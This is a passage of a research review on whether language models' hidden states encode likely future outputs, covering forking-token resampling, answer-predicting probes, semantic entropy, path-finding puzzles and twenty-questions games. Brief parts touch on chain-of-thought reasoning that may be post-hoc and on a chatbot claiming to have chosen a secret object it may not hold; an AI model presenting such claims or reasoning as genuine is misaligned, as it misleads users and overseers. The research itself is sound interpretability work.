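None of the couplet studies described here has shown that the strengths of the two features correspond to probabilities, with the more active feature standing for the more frequent ending. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how often each last word occurred under each of their interventions, from 500 samples per experiment, but they don't report whether the features' natural strengths match the natural frequencies of the endings. Maar and colleagues measured how steering changes the frequency of "night" and "light". This is closer, but it doesn't test whether the model's activations without steering match how often it produces each ending.

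The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could record the activity of every candidate word's feature at the newline for several hundred first lines, then sample many second lines for each without altering the features. If the features encode a distribution over endings, a candidate with twice the share of the activity should end the line roughly twice as often, or at least some fixed rule should relate activity to frequency. Turning one feature up in small steps should then shift the frequencies as the rule predicts. The comparison would omit candidates that have no feature in the transcoder, and there may be many of these, since the original researchers found planned words in only half the poems.

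Even a perfect match would cover only a small part of the sequence distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude ends the line with "rabbit" 70 per cent of the time, "habit" 20 per cent and something else 10 per cent. The entropy over these three outcomes is 1.16 bits. A line of eight tokens averaging 2.5 bits each has an entropy of 20 bits, so a hidden state that encoded the three weights exactly would account for less than 6 per cent of the uncertainty about the line. The rest is uncertainty about which line with a given end word Claude will write. Two active features for end words don't distinguish a line about a starving rabbit from a line about a lone white rabbit.

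## Multiple-choice reasoning: can the spread of final answers be read from hidden states?

The couplet studies did not compare the endings a model represents with how often it would write each one, which is hard to do when a line of verse can end in any of thousands of words. A multiple-choice question has only four or five possible answers, so researchers can have a model reason to an answer many times, count how often it chooses each one, and check whether its hidden states predict those frequencies.

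The frequencies estimate an outcome distribution, which is the probability of each final answer if the model continues from a given point. This is a coarse version of the sequence distribution, because the probability of answer B is the total probability of every continuation that ends in B, whatever its reasoning. The outcome distribution changes as the model writes, because each new token rules out every continuation that starts with a different token.

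### Resampling an answer at every token

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a four-step method for estimating the outcome distribution at every token of an answer. The method needs only a model's next-token probabilities.

1. The model writes one answer, called the base path, taking the most probable token each time. The researchers record the probabilities of the main alternatives at each position.
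2. They return to each position in turn. For every token with a probability of at least 5 per cent there, up to a maximum of ten, they keep the base path up to that point, add the token and sample 30 completions.
3. A second language model reads each completion and extracts its final answer.
4. The researchers average the answers, weighting each branch by the probability of the token that starts it. They also weight the completions within a branch by their own probabilities.

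Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token is "so" with probability 0.7 or "but" with probability 0.3. After "so", 90 per cent of completions end in B, and after "but", only 20 per cent do. Before sampling, the probability of B is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. After sampling, it is either 0.90 or 0.20. The earlier probability is always the weighted average of the possible later ones, so sampling a token doesn't change the probability of B on average, although any single sample can change it a lot.

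Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. They use a statistical model to find abrupt changes in the outcome distribution along the base path. In a separate test, they compare the branches at a single position, which can reveal a fork even where the base path shows no abrupt change.

### Forking tokens in GPT-3.5

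The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5, using about 30 questions for most of their seven tasks. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

One trivia question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. During the first part of its response, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and the outcome distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. If the model had sampled "Robin" at that position, the distribution would have been completely different. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40 per cent at the first token and nearly 100 per cent at the last, so measuring it only at the end would not have shown how close the model came to giving another answer.

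The statistical model detected at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 43 per cent of answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It detected changes in 7 per cent of short stories and in none of the answers to a simple coin-flipping puzzle. Some of these changes occurred at tokens that look trivial. In one word problem, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" switched the most probable answer between $3,528 and $504.

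Bigelow and colleagues take this as a sign that models may decide on an outcome as they write. They point out that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change their story to fit, but a language model might.

Their early curves made generation look more erratic than it is. With 30 samples, a true share of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is enough to produce a lot of spurious movement from one token to the next. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 MMLU questions, with 200 samples per branch, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most tokens hardly affected the outcome distribution, which was almost flat or drifted slowly over long stretches but still changed sharply at a few forking points. The remaining noise shrank with the square root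 of the number of samples, as ordinary sampling error does.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch in competition mathematics problems, gives a reason why short tokens can matter. The most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators, and an operator as short as a minus sign can change the result. On one set of problems, 83 per cent of the forks came during or just after a key step.

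### A book sale and the word "loss"

Forking Paths Analysis establishes what a model would do, without needing access to hidden states. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, and then examined the model's activations to find out whether they also encode the alternatives.

In the paper's main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is B, a 3 per cent profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows" and answered D, a 3 per cent loss. The word "loss", at token 114, moved the outcome distribution sharply away from B and towards D.

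The researchers tested whether they could still steer the model to B at different points in this answer. They built a steering vector from 500 completions that ended in B and 500 that ended in something else, using Maar and colleagues' method for rhymes. They took the vector from the position and layer that best separated the two groups. For each token of the base path, they sampled ten continuations, adding the vector to the hidden state at that token and at every token the model then generated. They measured success as the share of continuations that ended in B minus the share expected without steering.

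Steering worked fairly well until "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across positions, its success correlated with the probability of B without steering (R = 0.57, both on logarithmic scales). R averaged 0.64 over four problems. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is still uncertain and could take other paths.

That is useful for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence that the hidden states represent the other paths. Suppose the vector multiplied the odds of B by five wherever the researchers added it. Steering would then raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.77, a gain of 0.37, but would raise a probability of 0.01 to only 0.05, a gain of 0.04. Success would closely follow the original probability even though the vector had the same effect on the odds everywhere. The word "loss" also stays in the text after the model writes it, so later steering has to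 work against a sentence that already points to D.

The vector came from near the end of the completions, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so it may represent an answer the model has already given more than an answer it might give.

### Predicting the whole distribution from one hidden state

The second experiment tests encoding more directly. Zur and colleagues took ten algebra problems from the AQuA dataset and trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from that token's hidden state. The probes had to predict the probability of every answer, not just the answer the model eventually gave.

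They scored the probes by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. If outcome k has true probability oₖ and the probe predicts qₖ, then

KL = Σₖ oₖ × log(oₖ / qₖ)

This is the average extra surprisal from using the predicted distribution instead of the true one. It is zero when the two match. Suppose the true distribution is 73 per cent B and 27 per cent D, and the probe predicts 50 per cent for each. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.73 × log(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.5), or 0.11. If the true distribution were 80–20, the same prediction would have a loss of 0.19.

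| What predicts Llama's outcome distribution | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma-2 2B's hidden states for the same text | 0.19 |
| All probability on the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Someone reading a half-finished solution can often guess the answer. After "we can calculate the loss as follows", for example, a probe can predict D without any special access to Llama. Gemma processes the same words without access to Llama's internal state, so its hidden states give an idea of how much the text alone reveals. Going by the table, they account for about nine-tenths of the improvement over the majority baseline. Only the remaining improvement, from 0.19 to 0.11, is evidence that Llama's hidden states contain information about its future answers that isn't plain from the text.

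Even that step has another possible explanation. Gemma-2 2B is the smaller model and may be worse at following algebra, in which case a more capable model in its place might close the gap.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem in a related task, predicting whether an answer will be correct. It used the prompt and the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't yet stated a result. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same text did about as well as the hidden states when comparing answers to different questions. The hidden states kept an advantage when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's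 difficulty can't help.

The choice of test data is a bigger limitation. Zur and colleagues tested their probes on held-out tokens from the same problems they trained on. The later resampling work showed that the outcome distribution is nearly constant between forks, so a held-out token usually has neighbours in the training data with almost the same target. A probe could therefore do well by identifying which part of which solution a token comes from, without reading any general representation of "probably B, possibly D". Gemma's probe had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two models, but we can't infer from the 0.11 how well a probe would work on a new problem. Ten problems from one dataset and one small model are enough to make the idea worth pursuing, but not to establish it as a general fact about language models.

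### Larger models and unseen questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested probes on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Both write out their reasoning in a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU questions and tested them on 528 others that were not used in training, as well as on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

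Linear probes that read a single token's hidden state did little better than chance. This fits the worry about the small Llama study, although the models and training also differed. Attention probes worked much better. They learn which of the hidden states so far to combine, and they output a probability for each of the four answers at every point in the reasoning. The information about the answer is evidently spread over a few positions rather than present at every token.

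On MMLU, the probes predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of its reasoning. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one answer a probability above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. The model's answer to a hard question apparently depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

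Sometimes the probe's prediction changed partway through. In a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model compared the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction moved to the new answer.

The probes were also well calibrated, in that answers they gave a probability of 70 per cent were the final answer about 70 per cent of the time. This calibration can't show whether they read the outcome distribution, because Boppana and colleagues trained them on the answer from a single run of each question. Suppose a probe gives B a probability of 70 per cent on each of 100 questions. It would be equally well calibrated if the model chose B in 70 per cent of reruns of every question, or if it always chose B on 70 of the questions and never on the other 30. In the second case, each outcome distribution would have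 no spread, and the 70 per cent would only reflect the probe's inability to distinguish the two groups of questions.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting the current run and predicting how a model would behave over many reruns. Zur and colleagues compared their probes with resampled frequencies, which is the right target, but they used only a tiny set of problems. Boppana and colleagues worked at the right scale but with a different target. Training attention probes on resampled outcome distributions and testing them on new questions would combine the strengths of both studies.

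### Before the first token

Some of this information is present before a model writes anything. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small neural-network probes on the hidden states of prompts to predict features of the coming response. These included its length in tokens, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, and the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which it would give only after a sentence of explanation.

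The probes beat random guessing on all of these, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in their base models. They kept some of their accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another. They also predicted response length far better than the chat models did when asked to estimate the length of their own answers. In a further test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models within a family.

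Dong and colleagues call this "response planning" and count any better-than-trivial prediction as evidence of it. They generated only one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable token, so their labels don't show how outcomes are distributed. A story prompt that leads to a fox in 55 per cent of samples and an owl in 45 per cent would have the label "fox". Dong and colleagues suggest training probes on whole distributions, but leave that to future work.

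*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes closer by predicting a model's success rate on a question, which summarizes the outcome distribution in a single number. It applies linear probes to the hidden states at the end of the prompt and compares them with predictors that use only the prompt's words or length. The success rate was harder to predict from the hidden states when the models reasoned for longer, which resembles the slow rise on GPQA-Diamond.

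Baseline comparisons are essential for probes on prompts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model's first attempt at a program would work, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. A probe that measures difficulty can be very accurate without detecting anything about the particular program the model will write.

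### The spread over meanings

Outside multiple-choice tests, one answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a model could be completely sure of its answer and still spread its probability over many sequences. Semantic entropy measures only the uncertainty about meaning. Researchers sample several answers, usually about ten, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculate the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. The semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers mean Paris, and 0.88 bits if seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon.

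*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) showed that a linear probe can often predict from a single hidden state whether this entropy is high or low. For short answers, probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes on the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of the answer, did only slightly worse. The probes also worked for sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B.

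To check whether the probe responds to actual uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26 to 78 per cent and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

On one biomedical dataset, however, much of the success probably comes from just recognising the many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. Kossen and colleagues point out that this alone would give a high score.

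Semantic entropy also doesn't identify which answers the model might give. A model that splits its answers between Paris and Lyon has the same semantic entropy as one that splits them between Oslo and Bergen in the same proportions. The probes classify semantic entropy only as "high" or "low", so they support the claim that hidden states encode roughly how wide the distribution is, but not the claim that hidden states encode the answers in it.

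Two later studies extend the method. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to code, grouping programs that behave alike, and trains probes on hidden states from before and after the model writes its solution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a probe to estimate the probability of a particular meaning, such as "the capital is Paris", without drawing any samples. Hidden states for meanings of similar probability clustered together. This target is more detailed than entropy because it is a single entry in the distribution. The probe is meant to speed up text generation, not to explain how the model works.

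### Predictable is not the same as planned

Hanna and Ameisen, whose tests of couplets and articles appear in the previous section, object to calling any of this planning. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model doesn't need to represent a later number to write the next one. Accurate prediction alone is therefore not evidence of forward or backward planning.

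They repeated the story experiment by Dong and colleagues to see whether the readable information affected what the model wrote. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, their probes again did well at predicting the animal from the last token of the prompt. They then replaced that token's hidden states at every layer with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model they tested. In most cases the animal didn't change.

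The words before the animal's name also did not seem to point to a particular animal. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a squirrel would have fitted just as well.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the last token of the prompt stores a decision that determines the rest of the story. The model may still use information about the animal, though. The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could attend to the opening sentence at later tokens and arrive at the same animal again, as most models in the couplet studies could return to the rhyme word when researchers changed the newline. The probe results are also still evidence of encoding.

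Interventions have worked better in other tasks. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied whether a model will call an external tool, such as a search function. Probes could predict this before the model began its visible reasoning. Steering along the probes' direction reversed some of the decisions in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and the reasoning that followed tended to support the new decision. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

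Hidden states from the middle of a chain of thought can also affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single hidden states from runs with reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17 per cent of these states were individually enough to recover the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most states had no such effect, which fits the finding that information about the answer is concentrated at certain positions.

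These experiments show that models can use information about a likely outcome, but not that they use its probability. Pushing a model from one answer to another can work whether or not anything inside the model records how likely each answer was. As with the couplets, a graded test is missing. Researchers would need to shift a probe's reading from 70 to 40 per cent and check whether the resampled answers change to match. Path-finding puzzles allow tighter controls for alternatives the model doesn't choose, because researchers can list every route in advance.

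Models that reason at length may depend less on any such early representation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered hidden states towards a different final answer. This often changed the answers of ordinary instruction-tuned models, but in GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason before answering, the effect was negligible compared with steering in an irrelevant direction. On most datasets, probes could hardly predict that model's answer in advance, and on one dataset where they could, steering still failed. The paper suggests that a reasoning model works out its answer mostly within the chain of thought, so the answer depends more on the tokens it writes there than on any earlier leaning.

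## Path-finding puzzles: are the routes not taken represented?

The multiple-choice studies had to estimate a model's other possible answers by sampling. In a path-finding puzzle, the researchers draw the map, so they know every valid route before the model writes anything. The prompt lists connections between numbered points, called nodes, and the model must write a route from a start node to a goal. If a puzzle has exactly two valid routes, a model that solves it reliably puts nearly all its probability on one or both of them. Testing whether the model's hidden states encode this distribution then means checking whether they represent the route it doesn't write, and with what weight.

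Unlike the routes through a puzzle, the possible continuations of a story cannot all be listed. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories, and another language model picked out 23,355 events and labelled them by type, such as a change in a relationship. Probes on the hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did, but they outperformed text-only predictors only on the next event. The labels cover only the stories the models wrote, not those they might have written instead.

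Puzzles also remove most of the hints that ordinary words carry. Node numbers such as 17 and 4 have no association like the one between "carrot" and "rabbit" until the prompt connects them. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped maps, in which several branches of equal length leave a central start node and the goal is at the end of one of them. The branches look alike near the start, so a model that picks the right first node more often than chance must have used connections further from the start.

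### Turning hidden states into codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden states contain the valid route that a model doesn't produce. The researchers trained small transformers, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model, on millions of puzzles whose solution is a route from node 1 to node 2. In a simplified example, the connections are 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, so both "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are correct. The real puzzles also contain short side branches and decoys, which are routes as long as the valid ones that leave the start but never reach the goal. The valid routes and decoys share no intermediate nodes.

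For the short puzzles, which have two nodes between start and goal, the method has four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the researchers collect its hidden states at every token and every layer except the last. This gives about 590,000 numbers per puzzle.
2. A second network compresses these numbers into one of 256 codes. Its encoder picks the code and its decoder tries to rebuild the hidden states from that code alone, so training pushes the codes to preserve the main differences between prompts.
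3. Another network of this kind, trained on routes, gives each whole route one of 512 codes.
4. The researchers count how often each prompt code occurs together with each route code, and calculate the mutual information between them.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For codes a and b,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

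where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are only two prompt codes and two route codes, all equally common. If each prompt code always occurs with the same route code, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90 per cent of the time it is 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated it is zero.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer this method to a probe because a probe learns from the right answers. With the whole map in the hidden states, a powerful enough probe could learn to solve the puzzle itself. The network that compresses the hidden states never sees a route during training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem differently in a grid-navigation task. Its probe has to output all the moves at once, so it can't work out each move from the one before.

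Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that their values are meaningful only when compared with others from the same set-up. A choice among 256 codes carries at most 8 bits, but naming both valid routes in a short puzzle takes about 18 bits, because their four intermediate nodes can have any of 26 labels. So even if the hidden states contained both routes perfectly, the compression would lose most of that information. The method also averages over many puzzles, so it can't show what the model represents in any one of them.

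### How far ahead, and how much about the other route

The researchers first measured the mutual information between the prompt code and the model's final-layer hidden state at each later token. In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In the puzzles, it stayed high along the route. In short puzzles, the prompt code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

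How far ahead a model's output can be predicted from its hidden states therefore depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with probes on written reasoning. Hidden states generally contained little information about the coming tokens, with exceptions in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

For the branch experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues kept only the puzzles the model solved. They divided the prompt code's mutual information with the unused valid route by its mutual information with a decoy. A ratio above one means the hidden states contain more information about the unused route than about the decoy. They tested models trained in the usual way and models trained to predict the next two tokens at once.

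| Training | Short puzzles: ratio | Short puzzles: solved | Long puzzles: ratio | Long puzzles: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above one. This is good evidence that, before the model writes any of the route, its hidden states encode something about a valid completion it doesn't end up writing.

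How much they encode is harder to judge. The researchers compared the unused route with a decoy, so it could still be encoded much more weakly than the route the model writes. The drop from short to long puzzles is also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured the two differently. For long puzzles, which have four intermediate nodes, they calculated the mutual information with each node separately and took the average.

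A shortcut could also explain part of the result. In these puzzles, only the last nodes of the valid routes connect to the goal, "2". A model that marked every number listed next to "2" would mark half the intermediate nodes of an unused short route, a quarter of those of an unused long one and none of a decoy's, without tracing any route. Xu and colleagues exclude the shortest star-shaped maps from their tests because a model can solve them with this shortcut.

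Even ordinary next-token prediction requires some information about both routes. Every answer starts with the token "1", and the next token can be the first node of either valid route. A model that predicts this second token well has to give probability to both nodes, so it should have some information about the alternative route by then, whether or not it has worked out the rest of that route.

### A probe that could not read the labels

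*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It distinguishes three claims about a possible future. Prospective content means the hidden states contain information about that future, prospective processing means the model constructs or updates this information, and causal guidance means the information affects the choice. Content and guidance correspond to "encoded" and "used" in the first section. Processing adds the question of how the information got there.

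Sion's puzzles offer two actions, A and B, which lead to separate branches that end in rewards. The model answers with one letter. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, chose correctly in all 60 puzzles with branches two steps deep and in 48 of 60 with branches four steps deep. Sion then used a probe on the model's hidden state just before the answer to pick out the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Sion scored the probe on pairs of puzzles with the same best action but different rejected branches, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both puzzles. Independent random guesses would get 1 pair in 36 correct, or 0.028.

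Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe and the criterion for success before looking at the test data. The hypothesis failed: on 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline with no access to hidden states scored 0.195. The baseline used seven features of the text and the model's choice.

This could mean that Gemma didn't represent the rejected branch, or that the probe couldn't read the representation. Follow-up work on separate data suggested that the probe was seriously flawed. The probe compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each candidate's label, taken out of context. It couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named right beside the chosen action. Simple linear probes could easily read other facts from the hidden states, such as which letter Gemma would choose.

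Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with hidden states recorded where Gemma read each label in the prompt. The new probe identified the rejected state in about 0.69 of pairs. Each puzzle had only two states at that depth, so a control could predict the second state on the chosen branch and then name the other one. This control scored 0.82.

### Three routes and elimination

Suppose three routes leave a village, by the mill, the bridge and the ford. Two reach the town and one is a dead end, and each route is equally likely to be the dead end. A model takes the mill route, which reaches the town, and a probe has to identify the other route that does.

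| What the probe can read | Routes still possible | Chance of being right | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three names | Mill, bridge, ford | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Also that the model takes the mill | Bridge, ford | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Also that the ford is a dead end | Bridge | 1 | 0 bits |

The probe reaches perfect accuracy, although the hidden states need not represent the bridge as a way to the town. More data wouldn't fix this, because the answer follows from the other two facts in every puzzle.

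However, the decoy comparison by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rules out elimination as an explanation for the ratios they found. If the hidden states contained only the chosen route and the dead end, they would be at least as informative about the dead end as about the unused route, so the ratio would be one or less. The comparison doesn't rule out the shortcut of marking the goal's neighbours.

Sion's remedy was matched puzzles. In the village example, the bridge and the ford would swap roles in a second puzzle while the model still took the mill. A decoder that can use only the names and the chosen route has to give the same answer both times, so it is right in at most half the puzzles.

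In the actual experiment, the rejected branch split into two continuations of equal length, only one of which led to a reward. Swapping two labels in the rules changed which one did. Sion recorded Gemma's hidden states at the two candidate labels and put the altered rules later in the text. Because these states depend only on the text so far, they were bit-for-bit identical in both puzzles. Any success therefore had to involve the hidden state just before the answer.

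This time Sion first confirmed that the probe could read comparable facts about the chosen branch.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A state on the chosen branch, from 12 candidates | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| The rewarded continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| The rewarded continuation of the rejected branch, with identical label states | 0.521 | 0.5 |
| The same, with the altered rules before the labels | 0.703 | 0.5 |

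The score of 0.521 isn't distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18). Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a weak signal is possible, but a strong signal that this probe could read is unlikely. The result is exploratory. Sion decided against a confirmatory test because, even with 600 new families of puzzles, it would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small.

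The 0.703 result suggests that the missing information might be at the labels. With the altered rules placed first, Gemma could take them into account as it read each label and store there whether the label led to a reward. A decoder limited to the label states scored only 0.445, so the probe also needed the final hidden state. Gemma may keep facts about the rejected branch at the labels and never combine them into a route at the last token. Sion cautions that the experiment doesn't show which computation is responsible.

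Gemma also had little need to represent the rejected route at that point, because choosing between A and B only requires comparing the rewards at the ends of the branches. A linear probe could decode the size of the difference between those rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. The models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained had to write out a whole route, and either valid route was a correct answer. The positive and negative results can both be right, because the tasks differ in how useful it is to represent an alternative.

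### Prompt, stored relations or search

Information about an unused route sometimes comes straight from the prompt. Sion's original target was the final state of the rejected branch, until a check of 300 pilot puzzles showed that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the text, so a probe could have identified it from that number alone.

A model can also store relations that cover every route, whichever one it then takes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reconstructed how small transformers solved path-finding problems after training on carefully balanced examples. For every node in parallel, the network stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets to extend them. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. Such a network represents the routes not taken as a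 by-product of computing the whole map, without having to process them one by one.

Other networks seem to search more selectively. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on maps with three or more branches, and the successful models concentrated attention on the path from the goal back to the start. Such a model can find the right branch without following the others. This pattern was absent on maps with two branches. The researchers suggest that the model then follows one branch at random and, if it misses the goal, picks the other by elimination, much as a probe might.

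This kind of search doesn't reach far without written reasoning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look ahead at most five steps when trained only on the final answer, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with examples in its prompt. Models trained to write out the backtracking solved maps that required twenty steps. So on long routes, a model may have to write down an alternative before it can represent it.

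The clearest examples of active search over alternatives come from outside standard language models. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its hidden state and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a plan runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, which lets another plan emerge. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studied transformers that feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of a sampled token, which on path-finding tasks would represent only a single node. The hidden state was similar to the vectors of all the nodes the search had reached so far, and most similar to those at its frontier.

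None of this shows that an unused route affects a language model's choice. As Ma and Rui found with rhymes, a model may not use information that a probe can read. Neither Ustaomeroglu and colleagues nor Sion tested whether this information guides the model's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports such a test in a chess network. In positions with two promising lines of play, the researchers patched the network's activations at the square of the alternative first move, and the odds of the main first move rose. Patching the square of the alternative line's third move often had the same effect, so the network's choice depended partly on how a line it didn't play would have continued.

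Path-finding models would also suit the graded test that the couplet and multiple-choice studies lacked, because researchers can calculate each route's exact probability without sampling.

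## Twenty questions and hangman: is there a secret word before it is written?

In a path-finding puzzle, the map fixes the valid routes before the model writes anything, but in a guessing game the model has to choose the answer itself. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it usually replies that it has one in mind and starts answering questions. The object isn't in the text, so if the model has chosen one, the choice must be in its hidden states.

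Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object for twenty questions doesn't pick one. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every object that still fits remains possible, in what they call a superposition. They suggested a test that works in any chat interface that can regenerate the last reply: the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer. A chatbot that had picked an object at the start would name it again, while one that hadn't will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

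### Choosing early and choosing late

Suppose the game has four possible objects, all equally likely: a cat, an oak, a car and a spoon. An early player picks one at the start and answers truthfully about it. A late player starts without picking one and, for each question, works out the share of remaining objects for which the answer is yes, says yes with that probability, and crosses out the objects that no longer fit. At the end, the late player names one of the objects left.

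In one game, the guesser asks "Is it alive?", hears "yes", gives up and learns that it was the cat. The early player produces this game by picking the cat at the start, which has probability 1/4. The late player says "yes" with probability 2/4, because the cat and the oak are alive, and then names the cat with probability 1/2, so the game again has probability 1/4.

The two players match in every other game too. Let P₁ be the total probability of the objects left after the first answer, P₂ the total after the second, and so on up to Pₖ. The late player's probability of giving those answers and then naming object x is

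P₁ × P₂/P₁ × … × Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁ × p(x)/Pₖ = p(x)

which is the probability that the early player picked x in the first place. This is the same cancellation that turned next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole text. It also works when some objects are likelier than others.

So ordinary games, however many are played, can't show which kind of player produced them. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes twenty questions with the model as the answerer, ends the game in a loss if the model contradicts itself, so a careful late player would never lose.

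Regenerating the reveal does distinguish an early player from a late one. After "yes" to "Is it alive?", an early player who picked the cat names the cat every time, while a late player names the cat or the oak with equal probability, so ten of its reveals would all agree only once in 512 attempts. The regeneration has to start after the early player picks, because a player sent back to the beginning would pick again. The model also has to sample its tokens at random, because if it always takes the most probable token, it gives the same reveal every time, whether or not it picked anything earlier.

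### Identical transcripts, identical hidden states

Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* why a language model can't be an early player if all its text is visible. Identical text means identical hidden states, as with couplets sampled from the same line break. Suppose a thousand users send a model the same request to choose a secret number, and each gets the reply "DONE". If the model later reveals a 3 in some conversations and a 7 in others, the difference can only come from tokens it sampled after that reply.

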